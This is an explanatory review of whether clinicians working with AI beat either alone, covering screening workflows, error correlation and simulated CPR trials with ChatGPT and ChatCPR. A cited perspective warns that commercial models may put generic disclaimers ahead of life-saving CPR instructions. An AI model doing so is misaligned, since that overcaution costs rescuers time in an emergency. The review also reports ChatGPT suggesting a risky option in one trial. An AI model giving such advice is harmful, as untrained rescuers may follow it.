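# Clinicians working with AI, compared with either alone: evidence from simulated resuscitation and screening programmes

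## What is compared, and when two readers beat one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the medical work that clinicians used to do alone. Some read eye photographs or mammograms and flag those that look abnormal. Others are language models, like the one behind ChatGPT, which take a description of a patient and suggest a likely diagnosis or next step in treatment. Hospitals and screening programmes mostly use these systems to assist clinicians rather than replace them, hoping the two together will do better than either alone.

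Testing whether a clinician and an AI do better together than either does alone takes three measurements on the same task: the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the two together. A study that makes all three is a three-way comparison. It needs the clinician-alone arm to show that the AI helps the clinician, and the AI-alone arm to show that the clinician adds anything to the AI.

Researchers usually leave out the AI-alone arm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from many fields, not only medicine, in which people worked with generative AI. Their October 2026 release contains 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people without it. Only 171 of these, about 9 per cent, also report a score for the AI alone. In that subset, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

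### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that a clinician with AI does better than the clinician alone. Complementarity means that a clinician with AI does better than either the clinician or the AI alone.

People working with AI can easily do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have scored 4 points higher by copying the AI every time. The same researchers ran the same design on photographs of birds, where the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI,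 so the combination beat both, which is called complementarity. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to distrust the AI's advice, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and two tasks are not enough to settle it.

A small clinical study shows the same pattern as the hotel reviews. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians working alone on five cases averaged 28.97 points for quality, the AI alone 33.80, and physicians with the AI 33.62. Physicians clearly did better with the AI, and their scores varied less. The difference between physicians with the AI and the AI alone was well within chance (p = 0.79), though with five cases the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

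Researchers disagree about how much the comparison with AI alone matters. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats beating the unaided human as a low bar, because when the AI is more accurate, a person can clear it by always following the AI's advice, which leaves the person's role unclear. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the useful question for practice is whether physicians with AI beat physicians without it, since regulators require human oversight anyway. However, an August 2026 JAMA article by Emanuel and colleagues, as summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), argues that physician review may sometimes lower accuracy rather than protect it. Two of the JAMA article's four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care, and most of its evidence comes from written cases and simulated tasks.

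The case for the extra arm, which tests the AI alone, seems stronger, even for a hospital that would never let an AI act by itself. Under clinician supervision, a clinician sees the AI's advice and can correct it before or while someone acts on it. The clinician may overrule advice that was right or accept advice that was wrong, and the tendency to accept wrong advice is called automation bias. If the pair scores above clinicians alone but below the AI, a two-arm study of clinicians with and without AI would report a success. The extra arm would show the hospital that its clinicians are, on balance, making decisions worse than the AI's own, and the hospital could then change how they receive the advice.

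### Two ways to combine readers

Screening results can be compared numerically because each reader gives a yes or no answer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A reader can raise one by lowering the other. For example, someone who flags everybody has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. So a combination of readers clearly beats its members only if it is at least as good as each of them on both measures and better on at least one. If it is better on one measure but worse on the other, the comparison depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

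Programmes that divide the reading between AI and people mostly use one of two arrangements. In a triage filter, the AI reads every case first, and a human reads only the cases it flags. In arbitration, the AI and a human read independently, and a second human settles their disagreements.

Write s1, s2 and s3 for the sensitivities of the AI, the first human reader and the second, and p1, p2 and p3 for their specificities. Suppose also that their errors are independent. That means that among people with the disease, the AI's missing a case says nothing about whether a human will miss it, and likewise for false alarms among the healthy. For the triage filter:

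sensitivity = s1·s2

specificity = p1 + (1 − p1)·p2

A diseased case is detected only if both the AI and the human flag it, so the combined sensitivity is the product of their sensitivities. A healthy person can be cleared by the AI or, if the AI flags them, by the human. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same expressions for any two tests in series where both must be positive.

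For arbitration:

sensitivity = s1·s2 + [s1(1 − s2) + s2(1 − s1)]·s3

specificity = p1·p2 + [p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)]·p3

The first term is the share of cases on which the AI and the first human agree and are right. The square bracket is the share on which they disagree, and the second human gets a fraction s3 (or p3) of those right. Multiplied out, this is the formula that Böttcher and colleagues give for a majority vote among three tests, because the second human's vote only matters when the other two disagree.

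In this example, the AI has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.88. Eye-screening programmes call the people who read the photographs graders. The first grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the second has 0.95 for both. The last three columns of the table apply these figures to 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease.

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms | Human reads |
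|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.93 | 0.88 | 7 | 108 | 0 |
| First grader alone | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Second grader alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Triage filter (AI, then first grader) | 0.837 | 0.994 | 16 | 5 | 201 |
| Arbitration | 0.985 | 0.986 | 1 or 2 | 13 | 1,158 |

In theory, arbitration achieves complementarity, beating all three readers on both measures, but it requires more human reading than a single grader would do. The triage filter cuts reading by four-fifths and nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses more disease than any of the three would alone, because the AI's 7 misses never reach the grader, who then misses about 9 of the 93 cases that do.

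A triage filter can never be more sensitive than the AI or the human behind it. The usual remedy is to put a very sensitive test first and a specific one second, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* recommends for tropical diseases. Suppose the programme lowers the AI's threshold until it flags 99 per cent of diseased eyes and clears only 70 per cent of healthy ones. The filter's sensitivity rises to 0.891, just under the first grader's 0.90, and the grader now reads 369 photographs instead of 201. The filter saves labour but detects slightly less disease than the grader alone, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the programme would do with the freed hours.

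### When the readers miss the same cases

The figure of 0.985 depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests' errors are correlated. The assumption looks doubtful for readers of images, since a faint lesion or a blurred photograph is hard for everyone. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree more than expected by chance, the second test is less sensitive in the cases that the first one missed.

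A few shared misses are enough to undo the gain. Suppose that 5 in every 100 diseased eyes show no sign of disease that any of the three readers can see, that the readers' errors on the other 95 are independent as before, and that each reader's overall sensitivity is unchanged. The second grader then misses exactly those 5 eyes, and no vote among the three can catch them. In the extreme case the misses are nested, so that every worse reader also misses whatever a better reader misses.

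| How the misses fall | Arbitration, sensitivity | Triage filter, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.985 | 0.837 |
| 5 in 100 invisible to all three, the rest independently | 0.949 | 0.881 |
| Fully nested | 0.930 | 0.900 |

The second grader alone has a sensitivity of 0.95. In the middle row, the AI, first grader and arbiter together do no better than that. In the bottom row they do worse, because the best reader sees only the cases on which the other two disagree. The first grader still does better with the others than alone, so there is augmentation of a kind, but no longer complementarity.

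Dependence between the readers' errors has the opposite effect on the triage filter. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a gut disease of sheep, gives the general rule for tests in series. Their combined sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities, s1·s2, plus a covariance term, which is positive when the tests tend to catch the same cases. If the grader would have missed every case the AI misses, the filter loses no detections by withholding those cases. Shared false alarms, however, lower specificity. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes both effects for tests in general. If the grader would miss every case the AI misses, and the AI flags all of the grader's false alarms, the filter matches the first grader's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95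 with a fifth of the reading. Even if the dependence is unknown, the two sensitivities limit the filter's sensitivity in this example to between 0.83 and 0.90.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres to compare two workflows, one with two human readers and one in which a Google system replaced the second. Pairs of human readers arbitrated in both. The researchers also plotted the AI's unaided performance, but their main test compared the workflows. They followed the women for 39 months, which let them count cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round.

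If a flag from either reader had been enough, the human-plus-AI workflow would have caught 32.4 per cent of the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds and 34.0 per cent of those found at the next round. After arbitration it caught 8.8 and 8.1 per cent. Across all cancers, arbitration cut its lead in sensitivity over the two-human workflow from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2. The human arbiters had passed over most of the cancers that the AI had flagged and the first human reader had missed.

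That reading needs qualifying, because these cancers are by definition ones that ordinary human screening did not catch, so human arbiters were likely to struggle with them. Nor were the arbiters always rejecting good advice. Among 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, so it was right to flag those partly by luck. Arbitration also raised specificity from 88.2 to 96.8 per cent, as it is meant to. Still, the formula assumes an arbiter who is as good on disputed cases as on all the others, and Warren and colleagues found that arbiters fell far short of this on the cancers where the AI had most to add.

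Readers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's opinions. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared human second readers who saw a first opinion from an AI with those who saw one from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. The second readers were evidently more willing to contradict the AI, and they also dismissed a few cancers that it had found. Final accuracy was lower with the AI reading first (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised too many false alarms. A single fixed value for s3 can't describe a reader whose decisions depend on whether the first opinion came from an AI or a person.

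### One clinician weighing the advice

A clinician supervising an AI weighs its advice against her own impression and decides, rather than following a rule that counts votes. Shared evidence matters here too, because she can count it twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physician who doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already reflects the key test results, and who adjusts for them again. Economists use the term correlation neglect for the general mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same facts.

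The size of the damage depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model each party's evidence as a collection of cues and give each a capability, τH for the human and τA for the AI. Either one alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who ignores the overlap λ and gives the AI's evidence full weight is right with probability

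Φ( (τH + τA) / √(2(τH + τA + 2λτA)) )

The term with λ is the penalty for double counting. If τH = 2 and τA = 0.5, the clinician alone is right 84.1 per cent of the time and the AI alone 69.1 per cent. Together they are right 86.8 per cent of the time if their evidence does not overlap, 84.6 per cent if half of the AI's evidence is shared, and 82.8 per cent if all of it is, which is worse than the clinician alone. When a weak AI repeats what the clinician already knows, she becomes more confident but no better informed.

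In this model, a person who weighed everything correctly would never do worse than the better of the two sources. If that carries over to real tasks, a pair that scores below the AI alone, like the people judging hotel reviews, must be using the advice badly. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also neglected the dependence between those predictions and their own information. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two 2024 models. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, yet people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and GPT-4o alone did better than people working with it. Those people were not clinicians, and the model reduces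 judgement to a weighted sum, so its thresholds are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting results on a ward.

### Costs, and what a simulation can measure

A screening programme still has to decide how to weigh a missed case against a false alarm or an hour of a grader's time. Health economists convert all three into money and health. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, and a year in a state valued at 0.7 of full health counts as 0.7 QALYs. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of one strategy over another divided by the extra health it yields. If a new way of dividing the reading costs $600,000 more and yields 20 more QALYs, its ICER is $30,000 per QALY. The willingness-to-pay threshold is the most that a health system will pay for one more QALY, so this strategy is cost-effective at a threshold of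 $50,000 but not at $25,000. Fanshawe and colleagues note that the sensitivity and specificity of a test sequence are key inputs to such calculations, so an economic model that wrongly assumes independent errors will also get the ICER wrong.

Emergencies pose a different measurement problem, because researchers can hardly let an AI run a real cardiac arrest alone to test it. They use simulations instead, with a manikin or an actor as the patient. Researchers can then record what people decide, how long they take to start chest compressions or deliver a shock, and how closely they follow resuscitation guidelines. They can also present the same emergency to the clinician, the AI and the pair, which makes comparing all three much easier than on a ward.

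A simulated resuscitation can't measure survival. Faster treatment in a simulation is a reason to expect more survivors, but that inference depends on evidence from real patients, and a real arrest involves fear, noise and a body that responds to treatment in ways a manikin doesn't. Research on clinicians and AI generally has the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, found that most measured success by short-term task performance rather than by what happened to patients. Economic models of screening report life-years, but they calculate them from assumptions about accuracy, disease and treatment, not by following patients.

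## Untrained rescuers guided by ChatGPT, with and without a clinician

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly hard, fast pushes on the chest, keeps some blood moving until a defibrillator or an ambulance crew can restart the heart. The first person to reach the patient often has no medical training and needs instructions. A Harvard-led group ran two experiments on simulated cardiac arrests in which ChatGPT advised untrained people, either alone or under a clinician's supervision. In both, people trusted ChatGPT more when a clinician supervised it. In the larger one, they also made more accurate decisions with supervision, but took longer. Neither experiment tested a clinician advising people without ChatGPT, so although the results can suggest that a clinician adds something to ChatGPT, they can't show whether ChatGPT adds anything to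 a clinician's advice.

### The pilot: a one-minute call

Harari, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration for Decision Support in Telemedicine*, recruited 20 students aged 18 to 30 who had no medical training and had never performed CPR. Each wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlaid a virtual patient in cardiac arrest and a set of possible actions on their view of the real room. The students had ten minutes to work through the emergency by choosing among the actions, and they could type questions to ChatGPT on a nearby laptop.

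The researchers randomly assigned the students to use either ChatGPT alone or ChatGPT plus a one-minute audio call with a remote clinician. The clinician had access to the student's conversation with ChatGPT.

This was a limited form of clinician supervision. The clinician could see the student's questions and ChatGPT's answers, and could confirm or correct the advice aloud. The researchers describe no video link, so the clinician apparently knew about the patient only what the student had typed or said. The call took up a tenth of the available time, and the clinician had no obvious way to stop the student from following bad advice that ChatGPT gave after the call ended. The researchers don't report when the call took place, what the clinician said or how often they disagreed with ChatGPT.

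Harari and colleagues gave the students questionnaires and recorded their pulse and skin conductance with a wristband. They did not measure clinical outcomes, because CPR is difficult to perform in augmented reality.

| Measure | ChatGPT and clinician | ChatGPT only | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (0 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.027 |
| Perceived usefulness | 5.6 | 4.3 | below 0.001 |
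| Perceived ease of use | 4.8 | 4.6 | above 0.05 |
| Attitude towards use | 6.2 | 5.1 | below 0.001 |
| Intention to use | 5.7 | 4.5 | below 0.01 |
| System usability (0 to 100) | 75.2 | 74.8 | 0.827 |
| Heart rate variability (milliseconds) | 76.2 | 68.7 | below 0.05 |
| LF/HF ratio | 1.25 | 1.87 | below 0.01 |
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.49 |

The last p-value is impossible, because a p-value is a probability and can't exceed 1. The printed averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 0.86, so skin conductance still showed no detectable difference between the two kinds of help.

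Three of the differences reported as significant are harder to reproduce. The researchers compared trust and the heart measures using a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages. With ten people in each group, a t-test on the printed figures gives p-values of about 0.09 for trust, 0.11 for heart rate variability and 0.09 for the LF/HF ratio, all above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The mismatch may arise because the paper labels the clinician group's figures as means and the ChatGPT-only group's as medians. If mean trust in the ChatGPT-only group was about 3.6, for example, the printed p-value would be roughly right. Without the original data, these three differences are only suggestive.

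The result for perceived usefulness looks more reliable. The middle half of scores ranged from 5.0 to 6.2 in the clinician group and from 3.8 to 4.8 in the ChatGPT-only group, so the two ranges don't overlap. The results for perceived usefulness and attitude would both remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing the groups on nine measures.

The students may not have been rating the AI alone. They knew which kind of help they had, and those who had just spoken to a clinician may have given the AI a high score because they were rating the whole arrangement. Higher trust in the AI isn't necessarily good. It makes sense if the clinician catches ChatGPT's mistakes, but a student who relaxes because a clinician has looked at the chat once may be more likely to accept a later wrong answer. Supervision could then encourage automation bias, even though it was meant to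 prevent it. The pilot didn't measure whether students followed good advice and rejected bad advice, so its results can't show whether their trust was justified.

The null results are weak evidence too. Harari and colleagues conclude from the usability scores that participants found both versions equally user-friendly, but with only 20 people, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 9 points in either direction. A study with ten people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for research on human behaviour.

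### The larger trial

Harari, Shokoohi and colleagues then ran a trial with 54 people without medical backgrounds. The *International Journal of Medical Informatics* published it online in November 2024. They again simulated a cardiac arrest in an augmented-reality headset, but with three groups. One followed a paper guide, one used ChatGPT, and one used ChatGPT under a clinician's supervision. This time they measured how accurately people chose what to do and how long they took.

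The group using ChatGPT supervised by a clinician made more accurate decisions than either other group and reported the most trust in the AI, but also took longer to complete the scenario. The accuracy result is an advance on the pilot because it doesn't depend on how people felt about having a clinician available.

In one instance during the trial, ChatGPT suggested a risky option. An untrained rescuer has little chance of recognising such a suggestion as dangerous, especially when the rest of the advice sounds competent, but a clinician might stop it before the rescuer acts. One instance can't show how often supervision would matter in this way. If the three groups were of equal size, 36 people used ChatGPT. One event in 36 sessions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1 per cent, at which a supervisor would almost never need to step in, to about 14 per cent, at which leaving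 ChatGPT unsupervised would be reckless.

The paper guide is a useful comparison because a chatbot should at least improve on a cheap printed sheet. But the supervised group had both ChatGPT and a clinician, so when it does better than the paper-guide group, the result doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

### The missing clinician-alone arm

The table sets out the four combinations of ChatGPT and a clinician, and which experiment tested each.

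| | No clinician | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | Larger trial (paper guide) | Neither experiment |
| ChatGPT | Both experiments | Both experiments |

Both experiments include an AI-alone arm, which most studies leave out, but neither has an arm in which a clinician works without the AI. The larger trial therefore isn't a three-way comparison, even though it has three arms, and it can't show augmentation or complementarity.

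Both experiments are compatible with supervised ChatGPT being better than, equal to or worse than a clinician alone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people choose correctly 65 per cent of the time with ChatGPT alone and 80 per cent of the time with supervised ChatGPT. If they would manage 70 per cent with a clinician alone, the combination is better than either of its parts. If they would manage 80 per cent, ChatGPT adds nothing. If they would manage 90 per cent, ChatGPT makes the results worse, and the clinician would do better to give instructions without it.

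It isn't obvious which outcome is most likely. ChatGPT could help by leaving written steps on the screen that the rescuer can reread, and the clinician could quickly learn from the chat what has already happened. But the rescuer has to divide their attention between the patient, a laptop and a voice, and a clinician with one minute may use part of it reading the conversation instead of asking about the patient. The clinician's information also overlaps heavily with ChatGPT's, since both depend on what an untrained person has noticed. The clinician can ask the rescuer direct questions, such as whether the patient is breathing normally, but she could do that without ChatGPT.

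The missing arm, in which someone gives instructions by telephone without ChatGPT, is also the most realistic alternative. In many countries, trained dispatchers already give CPR instructions to people who call an ambulance. If a clinician has to take a call for every rescuer, supervising ChatGPT saves her no time compared with giving the instructions herself. The economic case would be stronger if one clinician could watch several conversations and join only those that went wrong, but in the pilot every student in the supervised group had a call with a clinician, whether or not ChatGPT had made a mistake.

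Advocates of supervision tend to cite the dangers of AI acting alone. *Establishing AI-driven evaluation standards and human-in-the-loop guidance for digital first aid education*, a 2026 perspective article, argues that relying only on AI in a sudden cardiac arrest carries extreme clinical risk. Besides harmful advice, it warns that a commercial model may put generic medical disclaimers ahead of life-saving instructions, so that the rescuer loses time or does nothing. It recommends involving a human who can see the scene by video. This is a reasonable argument against unsupervised ChatGPT, and the risky suggestion in the larger trial supports it, but it is equally an argument for having a human give the instructions without AI.

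Adding the missing clinician-only arm would not be difficult. Researchers could give another group the same call, clinicians and time limit, but no ChatGPT. Comparing that group with the supervised one would isolate what ChatGPT adds when a clinician is already on the line. The researchers would also need to record what the clinicians said, because a clinician who ignores the chat and recites standard CPR instructions is working alone, even in the supervised arm.

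### Accuracy against time

Speed matters more in cardiac arrest than in most of medicine. Ayers, a UC San Diego researcher who worked on ChatCPR, an AI instructor for bystanders, told MedCity News that CPR becomes less effective with every minute of delay. Supervision could therefore improve rescuers' decisions and still leave patients worse off if it delays CPR.

A simple model shows how the two effects trade off. Let qA be the chance that a rescuer makes the right decisions with ChatGPT alone, and qS the chance with supervision. Let d be the share of the patient's chance of survival that each minute of delay removes, and t the extra minutes that supervision takes. If a patient survives only when the rescuer decides correctly, supervision is worthwhile when

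qS(1 − d·t) > qA

or, rearranged, when

t < (1 − qA/qS) / d

Suppose, for illustration, that supervision raises the chance of correct decisions from 70 to 85 per cent and that each minute of delay removes a tenth of the chance of survival. Supervision then improves survival overall if it adds less than about 1 minute 45 seconds. If it raises accuracy only to 75 per cent, the limit falls to 40 seconds, which a clinician could easily spend reading the chat and asking what is happening.

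The model is crude, and its simplifications bias the acceptable delay in opposite directions. Many wrong choices reduce a patient's chances without eliminating them, so accuracy is less valuable than in the model and the acceptable delay is shorter. But the model also treats the whole delay as time before treatment starts. If the rescuer is already doing chest compressions while the clinician talks, the extra time may do very little harm.

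Total completion time, which was longer with supervision, is therefore a poor guide to the harm. A rescuer who starts chest compressions after 20 seconds and then spends two minutes discussing the next step has probably served the patient well despite the long completion time. Spending those two minutes on the phone before touching the patient may take just as long overall but lead to a much worse result. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording the time to the first compression and the length of any interruption.

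Both experiments had a supervisor ready, but rescuers using a real service would also have to reach a clinician by phone, with queues and dropped calls. The sensible design is probably for the AI to tell the rescuer to begin compressions at once, while the clinician joins and checks the later steps. That would keep most of the benefit of checking without delaying the most urgent action, but neither experiment tested it.

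### Heart rate variability as a measure of mental effort

The Harvard-led group also argues that supervision may make the task less mentally demanding, which matters because a frightened, overloaded person may miss instructions. Its main evidence is heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats.

According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review, researchers have commonly found that harder tasks raise heart rate and reduce its variability. The higher variability in the pilot's clinician group fits that pattern. However, the review also describes studies in which researchers could use variability to tell a task from rest but not a hard task from an easy one, and some in which measures of variability rose with workload.

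The LF/HF ratio is more contentious. It compares two kinds of variation in heartbeat: low-frequency (LF) rhythms, which repeat about every 7 to 25 seconds, and high-frequency (HF) rhythms, which repeat about every 2.5 to 7 seconds, roughly the pace of normal breathing. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* explains the original idea, which came from 24-hour recordings. If sympathetic activity produces the slow rhythms and parasympathetic activity the fast ones, then dividing LF by HF shows which branch dominates. Harari and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret the clinician group's lower ratio as a shift towards relaxation and reduced mental effort.

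Billman (2013), in *The LF/HF ratio does not accurately measure cardiac sympatho-vagal balance*, rejects that reading. From earlier experiments he estimates that parasympathetic activity accounts for at least half of the slow variation and sympathetic activity for a quarter at best. Writing P and S for the two kinds of activity, he approximates the ratio as

LF/HF = (0.5P + 0.25S) / (0.9P + 0.1S)

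With S and P both set to 1, the ratio is 0.75. Doubling P or halving S alone lowers it to 0.66, so a researcher who sees the ratio fall can't tell whether parasympathetic activity rose or sympathetic activity fell. Billman also cites an experiment in which researchers cut the heart's parasympathetic nerves and blocked the sympathetic effects with a drug. The ratio rose from 1.1 to 8.4 even though they had suppressed both branches. The usual reading of that rise would be that sympathetic activity had become dominant.

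His view now has official support. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, written for the Society for Psychophysiological Research, recommend against using the ratio as a selective measure of sympathetic activity. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context*, a 2026 review, also concludes that changes in the ratio are not reliable evidence of shifts in the balance between the two branches. According to *Everything Hertz*, Malliani, Pagani and their colleagues, who popularised the ratio, have published replies defending it against critics.

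The ratio could still be useful for measuring effort if it reliably rises when people work harder, even if nobody can say exactly which nerves are responsible. The evidence for this is mixed. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a 2024 review of research using a computer task that simulates a pilot's work, describes an experiment in which the ratio rose with workload but heart rate did not. In *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight*, heart rate varied with workload, but the ratio averaged 1.36, 1.41 and 1.56 at low, medium and high workload, a difference well within chance (p = 0.595). The ratio's standard deviation was at least 1.0 at each level, so people differed from one another far more than the average changed with workload. This is a serious problem for the pilot study, which compared average levels between two separate groups of about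 ten people and did not report how much each person had changed from a resting baseline.

Only the clinician group had to talk during the task, which complicates the comparison. Speaking disrupts the rhythm of breathing, which strongly affects heart rate variability, and Quigley and colleagues call it problematic to compare recordings with and without speech. *Speech Detection via Respiratory Inductance Plethysmography, Thoracic Impedance, Accelerometers, and Gyroscopes* reports that speech can change heart rate and blood pressure as much as a mentally stressful task does, or more. It is hard to say which way this biased the pilot. Speech tends to activate the sympathetic nervous system, which would have hidden a calming effect of the clinician, but slower and deeper breathing raises the variability linked to breathing. Separating these effects would require a recording of each student's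 breathing, which the pilot's list of measures doesn't include.

The wristband is another weak point. Such devices usually detect the pulse with light, and Quigley and colleagues warn that these signals are noisier than an electrocardiogram and deteriorate when people move. Errors matter more for heart rate variability than for heart rate, and a single missed beat in a two-minute electrocardiogram can inflate the variability estimate several times over. The students would have moved a lot as they turned between a virtual patient and a laptop keyboard.

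Even perfect heart measurements wouldn't isolate mental effort, since many mental states affect the heartbeat. A clinician's voice could reassure a student without reducing how hard they have to think, which would still be worthwhile. Skin conductance, which rises when sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands, didn't differ between the groups, although one might have expected a difference if the clinician group was much less aroused. In the larger trial the supervised group again had a lower LF/HF ratio, so chance is a less likely explanation, but it is still unclear what the ratio means. A better test of mental load would be to ask people how demanding they found the task and check whether they missed instructions or forgot steps.

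### Menu choices and an early model

Choosing chest compressions from a menu is much easier than doing them. A real rescuer has to push hard and fast enough, let the chest rise between pushes and keep going while tired. Someone in the larger trial could have scored full marks for decision accuracy without being able to do this. Consulting ChatGPT was also easier in the headset, because nobody had to take their hands off a patient's chest to type a question. A spoken system would avoid that problem, and testing one properly would require a manikin that records the depth and rate of compressions.

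The participants may have found the technology easier to use than a typical bystander would. The pilot's students were about 21 on average, while many cardiac arrests happen at home, where the only witness may be an elderly spouse. If the larger trial's groups were equal in size, each had 18 people, so the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of almost a full standard deviation or larger.

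The pilot used a model that is now several generations old. The paper calls it "ChatGPT 3", which probably means GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. *ChatGPT’s Performance in Cardiac Arrest and Bradycardia Simulations* found that between January and May 2023 ChatGPT could not interpret images, including heart tracings, so the researchers had to describe the heart rhythm to it in words. In the pilot, a student who had never dealt with a cardiac arrest had to provide similar descriptions.

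*Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study by Scquizzato and colleagues of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to questions about cardiac arrest and CPR. The answers averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, but those about CPR scored lower than the rest, and the text was difficult to read. Laypeople, who are less able to spot gaps in the advice, rated the answers' overall value at 4.6, against 4.0 from professionals. This is a further reason not to treat the trust scores in the Harvard-led experiments as a sign that the advice was good.

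Models have improved since then. In Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, the tool's developers report that general-purpose models averaged 90 per cent on a checklist of the minimum steps for coaching CPR and 70 per cent on a fuller list. As models make fewer mistakes, a supervisor has fewer to catch, but consulting the supervisor still takes about as long. So the balance between accuracy and delay that the larger trial found with its version of ChatGPT may already be different for current models.

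## An AI instructor compared with emergency dispatchers

Emergency dispatchers already coach callers through CPR by telephone without AI, but the Harvard-led experiments had no such arm. In May 2026, Desai and colleagues published a comparison of dispatchers and the AI instructor ChatCPR in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. On 12 recorded emergency calls, ChatCPR gave more complete instructions than the dispatchers had. The developers present ChatCPR as support for dispatchers rather than a replacement, but the study tested dispatchers and ChatCPR only separately, so it can't show augmentation or complementarity.

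The developers chose cardiac arrest because help often comes late. According to Sensible Medicine, American dispatchers take about 75 seconds to recognise an arrest, and chest compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. About 9 per cent of patients whose hearts stop outside hospital survive.

Bystanders seem to rely heavily on dispatchers. HealthDay's *Bystanders More Readily Perform CPR If 911 Operator Instructs* (2024) reports that, in a study of nearly 2,400 emergency calls in North Carolina, bystanders gave CPR to 40 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women when an operator helped, against 11 and 9 per cent without help. For each sex, the two figures add up to roughly the overall CPR rate of 52 per cent, so they are probably percentages of all patients, whether or not an operator helped. If so, an operator helped with about four-fifths of bystander CPR, but the figures don't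 show how many of those bystanders would have started without help.

### Building and scoring ChatCPR

The researchers scored instructions against two checklists drawn from resuscitation guidelines. The "minimally viable" list covers the basics, such as where to press on the chest and how fast. The "maximally effective" list covers everything the rescuer should hear to give the patient the best chance, including the instruction to let the chest rise fully between pushes. Each score is the percentage of a list's items that the instructions satisfy.

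They first tested six general-purpose models on simulated emergencies, including drowning and a collapse while jogging, with patients from toddlers to elderly people. According to UC San Diego's press release, *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, scores on the basics ranged from 79 per cent for Gemini to 97 per cent for Grok and Claude. Scores on the full list ranged from 61 per cent for Llama to 75 per cent for ChatGPT.

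An older model had shown a similar weakness in 2023. *ChatGPT's Performance in Cardiac Arrest and Bradycardia Simulations* tested GPT-4 on a scripted cardiac arrest 20 times, using American Heart Association guidelines for the drugs and procedures that professionals add to CPR. GPT-4 recommended starting CPR and attaching a defibrillator in every run, but in only two did it recommend getting access to a vein or bone, which the team needs for giving drugs. Its median score was 69 per cent. It scored only 42 per cent on bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. In every bradycardia run it recommended half the correct dose of atropine, and it went back to that dose after the researchers corrected it. The association's earlier guidelines gave the lower dose, so GPT-4 had probably learned from out-of-date text. The study did not include a group of clinicians for comparison.

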